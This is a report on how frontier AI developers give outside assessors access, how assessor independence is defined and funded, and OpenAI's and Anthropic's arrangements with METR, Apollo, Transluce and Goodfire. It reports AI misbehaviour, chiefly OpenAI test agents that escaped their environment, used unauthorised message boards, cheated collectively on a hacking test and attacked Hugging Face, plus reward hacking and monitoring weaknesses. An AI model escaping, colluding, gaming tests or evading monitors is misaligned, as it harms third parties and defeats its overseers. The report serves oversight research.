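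RUSI's framework would help assessors challenge a refusal of access, though it doesn't entitle them to any particular access, and RUSI deliberately leaves "sufficient access" undefined. A developer that rejects a request on security grounds would have to say which risk it is worried about, and the assessor could then propose a specific control. RUSI also suggests legal protection for assessors who do research in good faith, which the Forum doesn't mention. The overview RUSI published with *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

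The framework deals mainly with people who misuse or mishandle access. It sets aside models that misbehave on their own, as happened in the testing incidents a few months later.

RUSI's labels could also cause confusion. RUSI calls for a shared vocabulary and takes the names AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but it puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, while they put both in AL1. An assessor offered "AL1 access" would have to ask which definition the developer meant.

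### Staff time and trade secrets

Providing access also requires the developer's staff to spend time setting up accounts, preparing documents, answering questions and supervising the work. The people who know how to do this securely may already be busy with a release, which a longer assessment can delay. The developer may also keep changing the model during the 20 business days, so that the assessor tests an outdated version.

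Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle communication with the assessor, and using standard terms such as AEF-1 to avoid negotiating every contract from scratch. Both would help, but deep access would still be burdensome for companies. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the burdens because companies often undergo outside assessments voluntarily. This isn't very persuasive, since companies have so far accepted mostly shallow access, which is much less of a burden.

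Information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety has been a key sticking point in past negotiations, according to a person familiar with them cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing such material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. With a summary, though, the auditor has to trust that the system left out nothing important.

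*Frontier AI Auditing* says that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claim. Financial auditors have similar rules for missing evidence. The Forum's guidance gives assessors no such rule, but they can at least report what they were unable to see, if their contracts allow it. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks embedded assessors to be transparent about the nature of their access and companies to help them do so.

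## How is independence defined?

The Frontier Model Forum defines independence mainly by how an assessor works. An independent assessor forms its own judgement, stays separate from the model's development and, for some kinds of assessment, chooses its own methods. The guidance has no rules about payment, shareholdings, past employment or control over publication, which most people would probably ask about first. Several assessors have written their own rules on these, but they disagree about whether to accept money from the companies they assess.

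### Independence of method

The Frontier Model Forum lists "independence of judgment" among the features that effective assessments generally share. Assessors who replicate a developer's tests must also be independent of the development process, which presumably rules out anyone who helped train the model. Holistic reviewers need enough independence to challenge the assumptions in the developer's argument. For robustness assessments, the Forum adds "methodological independence", meaning assessors develop and select their own tests.

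This kind of independence is valuable because an assessor who relies on the developer's tests will miss whatever those tests miss. But a firm could have it and still depend on the developer financially. It could design its own hacking tests, run them without help and write its own conclusions, while getting 90% of its income from the developer. The Forum's guidance would not stop the developer from calling that firm independent.

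The Forum also says little about how to establish independence. The guidance's section on the key elements of assessment lists four principles for all assessments: rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and security readiness. It adds independence only for robustness assessments. The security principle includes specific duties, such as following confidentiality agreements, but the Forum doesn't explain how an assessor would demonstrate independent judgement. This vagueness makes it easier for the Forum to accept "sufficiently independent" employees of the developer as assessors.

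### What the guidance leaves out

| Question | What the Forum's report contains |
|---|---|
| Who may pay the assessor, and on what terms? | No rule, though it lists "sustainable funding models" as unfinished work |
| May the assessor or its staff own shares in the developer? | No rule |
| May staff have worked for the developer recently, or be about to? | No rule beyond independence from the development process |
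| Who selects the assessor? | No rule, though it assumes that developers engage assessors and says they need careful selection |
| Who controls publication? | No rule, though it says the field needs protocols for sharing findings while protecting sensitive information |
| May the assessor say what it was not shown? | No explicit rule, though it expects transparency about limitations |

The report describes practice and doesn't prescribe it, so Forum members' contracts with assessors may cover all six questions even where the report gives no rule. But outsiders usually can't read those contracts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, had to judge independence from observable signs because the contract terms were secret.

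### How honest results can mislead

These rules matter even if nobody lies, because an assessment involves many judgement calls. An assessor can make each one defensibly and still produce an overall result that is biased towards the developer.

Payment can influence an assessor's judgment calls, particularly if the assessor hopes for another contract. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Some of these cases are bound to be debatable. An assessor who wanted to please the developer could decide every doubtful case in the way that made the model look safer, and each decision would seem reasonable on its own.

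*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) illustrates the danger with Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The paper adds that, according to research on financial auditing, such incentives systematically bias findings towards what management wants.

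The comparison is most relevant when one firm sells two services to the same developer. NPR reported that Accenture has assessors inside Anthropic and a separate business relationship to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. The two companies' press releases didn't address this potential conflict, though the relationship doesn't show that the assessors are biased. The comparison is weaker for an assessor that takes no fees, although it can still depend on a developer in other ways.

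Shares create a similar incentive without any payment from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors come from AI companies and often can't sell their shares for a certain period. Such a person could act on this incentive without hiding a finding. For example, they might stop trying to break a safeguard after a week, when another week would have succeeded, and truthfully report that they found no way through.

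Past and future jobs can affect an assessment in subtler ways, even if the facts in the report are correct. A former employee of the developer may be too quick to accept an explanation from old colleagues, and someone who hopes to work there might describe a serious flaw as an area for improvement.

A developer that selects its assessor can influence the result before any work begins. Suppose a framework's threshold is 50 out of 100, and five competent assessors using different methods would score the same model at 38, 44, 47, 53 and 58. A developer that knows their methods can hire the one likely to report 38. The public would see a score well below the threshold from an honest assessor, although two of the five would have scored the model above it.

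Control over publication can do even more damage. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that any one assessor has a 50% chance of finding. The developer hires three assessors, who work independently, and publishes only the reports it likes. The chance that at least one of them finds nothing is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

So the developer will usually have a truthful, reassuring report to publish. By the same calculation, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one assessor found the ability. The developer could solve this problem by agreeing, before seeing the results, to publish all three reports.

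Finally, an assessor may be unable to say what the developer withheld. Finding no evidence that staff bypassed safeguards means little if the developer refused to share the access logs. The Forum's principle of transparency about limitations suggests that the assessor should disclose the refusal. But the Forum also expects assessors to follow confidentiality agreements, which could forbid that disclosure, and it doesn't say which should take priority.

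In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) warned that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could use a favourable report to answer its critics while withholding unfavourable ones.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, defines independence in more detail. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that is separate from the Frontier Model Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a version of AEF-1 updated on 4 December 2025 and lists the standard's first author as Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the assessor Transluce. People who do assessments therefore helped write the standard.

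Two conditions in the Frontier Model Forum's guidance directly concern independence. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the assessor, and the assessor must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist includes more specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

The checklist helps readers interpret an evaluation's results. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, rather than the five OpenAI had agreed to. It also noted that, according to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers can therefore put less weight on the fact that SecureBio didn't find something, although the disclosure didn't get SecureBio any more time.

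The AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions for embedded assessors in its open letter of September 2026. Their organisations should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, depending on what counts as significant. The AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ, which would make it harder to choose a single sympathetic assessor.

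Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes:

- **Recent and future jobs.** The question about employment covers only people who work for the developer at the time. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
- **Competitors.** The ban on control applies only to the developer under assessment. OpenAI could control an assessor that examines Anthropic without breaking that rule, although the assessor would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it.
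- **Relatives.** An assessor could give their shares to a sister, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal it.
- **Donors.** The standard doesn't require disclosure of stakes that an assessor's donors hold in AI companies.

Some of these gaps have already come up in practice. According to Bak-Coleman, one person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently volunteered the information. He also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control over Goodfire.

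The checklist does have gaps, but they may matter less than Bak-Coleman suggests. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, so a conscientious assessor would mention a job offer or a sister's shares without a specific question. A less conscientious one could use the gaps to avoid mentioning them. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would be an easy improvement.

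Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may worry that the developer won't invite it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to assessors. Disclosure doesn't remove this pressure. GovAI recommends agreeing on clear access rights at the start, so that a developer is less likely to restrict access midway. It also says that rotating assessors can reduce the risk of capture over repeated engagements. Neither measure guarantees that a critical assessor will be invited back, and rotation replaces critical assessors as well as friendly ones.

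### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. It also says it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does receive significant amounts of free tokens from developers, which let it run their models without paying. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

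METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. This is more candid than simply claiming to be independent. But the companies give METR free tokens, and if they stopped, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less testing.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. To limit the resulting conflicts of interest, it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that evaluation.

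These are good rules, and the last one deals directly with employees who hold shares. But a fixed fee still gives Apollo a reason to want the next contract. METR's refusal of fees therefore seems somewhat safer, though only an assessor that can find donors can do the same.

Transluce has an independence and transparency policy, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) gives specific terms for one engagement. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for conflicts of interest, so it helps decide whether its own assessors are independent enough.

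Transluce controls the content of its report, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. It will state what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This disclosure requirement is probably the most useful of Transluce's terms, and the Forum's guidance has no equivalent. Readers will know that evidence is missing and whether Transluce thinks it matters, though they still won't see the evidence itself.

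### The benefits of close contact

An assessor with no connection to a developer would not have these conflicts, but it could examine only what the public can see. Contact with the developer's staff helps assessors find the right documents and understand how a system works, which is one reason the Forum favours discussion between them during a holistic review.

Assessors can work closely with a developer and still report problems. In March 2026, a METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. An outsider would have struggled to run that test. But we can't tell from this case how often assessors hold back, because findings they softened or left out wouldn't appear in the record.

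A strict ban on past ties would shrink an already small pool of assessors. One alternative is to draw on a wider group. Anka Reuel, a Stanford PhD candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can do this work too. Another option is to keep people with ties on the team but leave the final judgements to colleagues without ties. Bak-Coleman describes a similar rule at two American heart associations, where experts with relevant industry ties can join a discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

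### Who pays for assessment now

Assessors need a lot of money, partly because developers want to hire the same people. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, explains that METR has to compete directly with developers for people who can judge the developers' increasingly complex safety arguments.

METR has been unusually successful at raising money. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or roughly $15 million in total. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments, nearly five times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. For example, in October 2024 the philanthropic Audacious Project announced funding that included about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).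 That was more than METR's total contributions for that year.

METR's supporters also include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says in *Why donate?* that relying on a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. This makes sense, since an organisation with many donors can keep operating if it loses one. Other non-profits appear more dependent on a single funder, such as Epoch AI, which studies AI trends and runs benchmarks. Its *Support Us* page lists a $22.7 million donation in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which had already given Epoch several million dollars, and smaller amounts for particular projects.

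Donors can introduce biases of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires, charities linked to effective altruism and people moving between jobs tie the AI Evaluator Forum's members closely to the AI industry. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman isn't neutral either, since he dismisses the idea that AI will soon destroy humanity as a crank claim. But he is right that refusing company money doesn't make an assessor independent of everyone. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring results, while one who fears catastrophe might be more likely to fund assessors who find danger.

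### The proposal for a pooled fund

On 31 July 2025, four days before the Forum published its report, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies contribute to a common fund that would select and pay assessors, so that developers would pay for assessments without paying their own assessors. They suggested that the Forum start the fund by bringing the founding members together and providing the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

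Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19–100 billion, that comes to about $10–50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie say is similar to what large American companies typically pay their financial auditors. If all six Forum members contributed that much, the fund would receive $60–300 million a year.

Limited audits cost an estimated $300,000–$600,000 each, so even $60 million would pay for at least 100 a year. The field's few dozen organisations probably couldn't carry out that many, so a well-funded scheme would have to spend much of its early money on training people.

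An independent non-profit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them between companies after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

A fund like this would stop developers from choosing the assessor with the most favourable methods, and would greatly weaken assessors' incentive to please developers in order to be paid for further work. Its managers could also insist on publishing every report. But each developer would still control access to its models and documents, so assessors would still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. If contributions were voluntary, a developer unhappy with its treatment could stop paying.

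The pooled assessment fund would also need its independence protected. Koivula and Tlaie cited the Meridian Institute's independent management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the Forum has since taken over managing that fund. If the Forum also managed the assessment fund, the fund would answer to a board made up entirely of representatives of the companies being assessed.

The Forum's report contains no plan for a pooled fund, though it was published too soon after the proposal to be a considered reply. The Forum does acknowledge the underlying problem, saying that without "clear economic models and coordination structures", the field can't develop the depth and scale it needs.

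## How has OpenAI worked with outside assessors?

For several years, OpenAI has had outside assessors test its models before release, and in 2026 it began letting some of them work inside the company. It has offered these embedded assessors much more than the Frontier Model Forum's guidance suggests, including access to unreleased models and training data. But OpenAI decides what each assessor may investigate and can redact what they publish. Critics say its latest agreements, from November 2026, fall well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

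### Testing before release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early checkpoints of its models, which are versions from partway through development. The teams use their own methods to study a particular ability, and their results supplement OpenAI's own tests under its Preparedness Framework. In 2025, outside teams tested GPT-5 on hacking, scheming, planning laboratory work, and working by itself over long periods.

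In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI said it gave the assessors of o3, another 2025 model, both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates because later training can change a model. With both, an assessor can do most of the work on the early version and then check whether the results still hold for the final one.

In 2026, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. It compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, according to Apollo's *Scheming research* page. Such comparisons can show whether a bad tendency is growing, even if nobody knows what level would be dangerous.

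The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. SecureBio had four business days, which was probably enough time to run existing tests, but not to develop new ones or follow up many surprising results.

OpenAI (2026) said in August that it lets assessors use a version of the model with weaker safeguards in some hacking tests, to measure the model's underlying ability. Assessors may also keep testing after launch. According to OpenAI, in 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version.

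OpenAI reviews assessors' drafts before they publish. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential or risky information, not to influence the conclusions. It also says it compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing, regardless of their findings.

METR disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team, which wasn't true of any other report on METR's website at the time. A lawyer might reasonably check a draft for trade secrets. It is harder to see why a communications team should approve an independent safety report, since part of that team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

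In the Forum's terms, most of this testing is robustness assessment, because the assessors choose their own methods. The assessors' access is close to what the Forum suggests for this kind of work.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. According to The Decoder, the public report documents dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

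This exercise went beyond the Forum's guidance because METR examined how the companies behaved as well as what their models could do. METR also designed it to be repeated periodically, so that assessments could happen between releases.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour and publish the terms of their engagement. According to The Decoder, METR had recently called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the companies' own investigations.

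Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was working as a contractor for METR. OpenAI invited them for two days, then had them back twice, for a total of six days. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and arranged conversations with its staff, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). The transcripts were extremely long, and if all three investigators worked on all six days, each would have had to read about 72 a day to finish them. The investigators stayed until ten each night and used AI to do much of the reading.

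That made the evidence less reliable. Wijk said the AI was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the agents' reasoning. It also came from the same model family as some of the agents under investigation, so it may have had some of the same blind spots.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on a hacking test and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

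METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but the company covered the cost of the AI they used, which METR valued at about $400,000. Without this support, the investigators could have read only a small part of the data.

According to a statement at the start of the report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing and otherwise assume that the conclusions rest on what the investigators saw.

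The investigation's main weakness was its narrow scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed that it would cover the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators couldn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned fixes were good enough. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

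Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of what happened. He thinks the breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was. There may also be many other incidents to investigate. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

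Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. The team would presumably have missed this if OpenAI had kept to the original limit of two days.

None of the Forum's three functions fits an incident investigation very well. This one came closest to an open-ended robustness assessment, because the investigators chose their methods, though not the limits of their inquiry. It also informed OpenAI's own analysis, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It was not confirmation, because the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

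The transcripts and staff interviews went beyond what the Forum suggests for open-ended work. But the investigators got less than it suggests in one respect, because they couldn't send prompts to the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't test whether the agents would do the same thing again under different conditions.

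### The monitoring pilot

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August and involved one researcher from each organisation. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

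They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot, so their results may be a poor guide to how well the current system works.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

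That last condition makes the summary much harder to interpret, because a reader might see the same text whether OpenAI had removed a serious finding or there had been none. METR had been able to address this in its Hugging Face report by stating whether the redactions mattered. The two groups said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

In the Forum's terms, the pilot was adversarial testing. The researchers had access to internal code and engineers, which is well beyond what the Forum suggests for such work and probably helped them find weaknesses they couldn't have found by sending prompts. But only OpenAI benefited fully, because the public saw so little of the report.

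### The October dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

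The researchers gave a different account a week later. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three fired researchers also published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, urging the company to keep its promise to let outside assessors in. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according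 to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found clear policy violations and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It also said it was finalising contracts with assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI didn't specify what the researchers had shared or with whom.

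Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Many companies would fire researchers who passed on trade secrets. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make assessors' work harder. Employees who don't know why OpenAI fired the three can't know how much they can safely tell an assessor, so they may say very little. OpenAI could make this less likely by publishing clear rules on what its staff may share.

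### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. Depending on the assessment, these organisations get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The newsletter thezvi quotes the announcement at length, and ITPro and Transluce give further details:

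| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access | Closest Forum function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Holistic review, plus open-ended testing |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Supplementation |
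| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Open-ended testing |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Methodology review |

All four arrangements offer assessors access to material that the Forum's guidance allows a developer to withhold. The public is likely to learn much more from some of these arrangements than from others.

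**Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough for evidence to refute. For example, a single clear attempt at subversion during internal use would disprove the third.

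But Apollo can look for such an attempt only in the models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or would reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

**METR** will study one large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this study is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. If METR found nothing wrong, it would learn something about OpenAI's largest run but much less about the others. METR and OpenAI have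 preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

**Transluce** will work on site for six weeks from early December. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of its own tests. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two intend to do a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results inform decisions to release a model. Those decisions may be the more important thing to assess, because good tests do little for safety if the company ignores the results.

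**Goodfire's** work is the hardest to call outside assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve training, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The newsletter says this seems a lot like contract work. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor might be reluctant to offend a company that could make another offer.

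### Redaction, testimony and disputes

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions.

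The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation for Transluce. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and if Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it would have to leave that out of its public report. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will see them.

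Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it can establish the facts independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming them. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if the system's logs showed the gap. Without access to the logs, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

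This rule is sensible because an employee can be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. But it lets OpenAI block a true statement by declining to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often, but readers would still not learn what the employee had said.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if necessary. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though Transluce describes it as independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an independent mediator, which would give the assessor a stronger position.

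AI companies also worry that embedded assessors could take proprietary information to rivals, as the Straits Times noted. A cooling-off period, during which former assessors couldn't work for a competitor, would address this. The terms Transluce has listed include neither that nor a waiting period before an assessor can take a job at OpenAI. The waiting period would do more for independence.

### Altman's pledge

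On 12 September, Altman promised independent assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, matching a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The November announcement cited the White House accord but didn't mention this promise, according to thezvi. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo has said that truly independent scrutiny requires employee-level access, and calls its pilot an ambitious first step, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*.

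Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the assessors' scopes are very narrow. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees are useful to assessors because "they tell you what you're missing".

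Even Apollo, which has access to staff, can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both men have a dispute with the company, but the published terms largely support them on this point. Another criticism, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

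In explaining why it limits access, OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that its rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the work. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said assessors are getting the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

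These reasons justify some of the limits. An assessor studying one training run doesn't need the company's product plans or legal advice, which its Slack messages may well contain. Trying a new arrangement on a small scale before expanding it is also sensible, and OpenAI may expand this one, since it plans longer assessments in 2027.

The restrictions on talking to employees are harder to defend. OpenAI can already redact confidential information before publication, so the list of approved employees adds little protection against a public leak. It does make it less likely that an assessor learns a secret and later takes it to a rival. But OpenAI also helps choose whom assessors interview, and the list may leave out an employee who knows about a problem. After the October dismissals, that employee might also be unwilling to ask the company for permission to talk. A confidential channel that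 any employee could use to contact an assessor would help, and it wouldn't require OpenAI to give anyone access to its Slack or code.

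## How has Anthropic worked with outside assessors?

Anthropic has let METR examine its models, its written safety arguments and, from August 2026, its records of how fast its research is progressing. In October it gave six METR staff roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. This is much more access than the Frontier Model Forum's guidance recommends. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's most important finding, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

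### Testing before release

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published its own summary on 22 September 2026. In the Forum's terms, this was an open-ended assessment, for which the Forum suggests giving assessors little more than a representative version of the model. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first.

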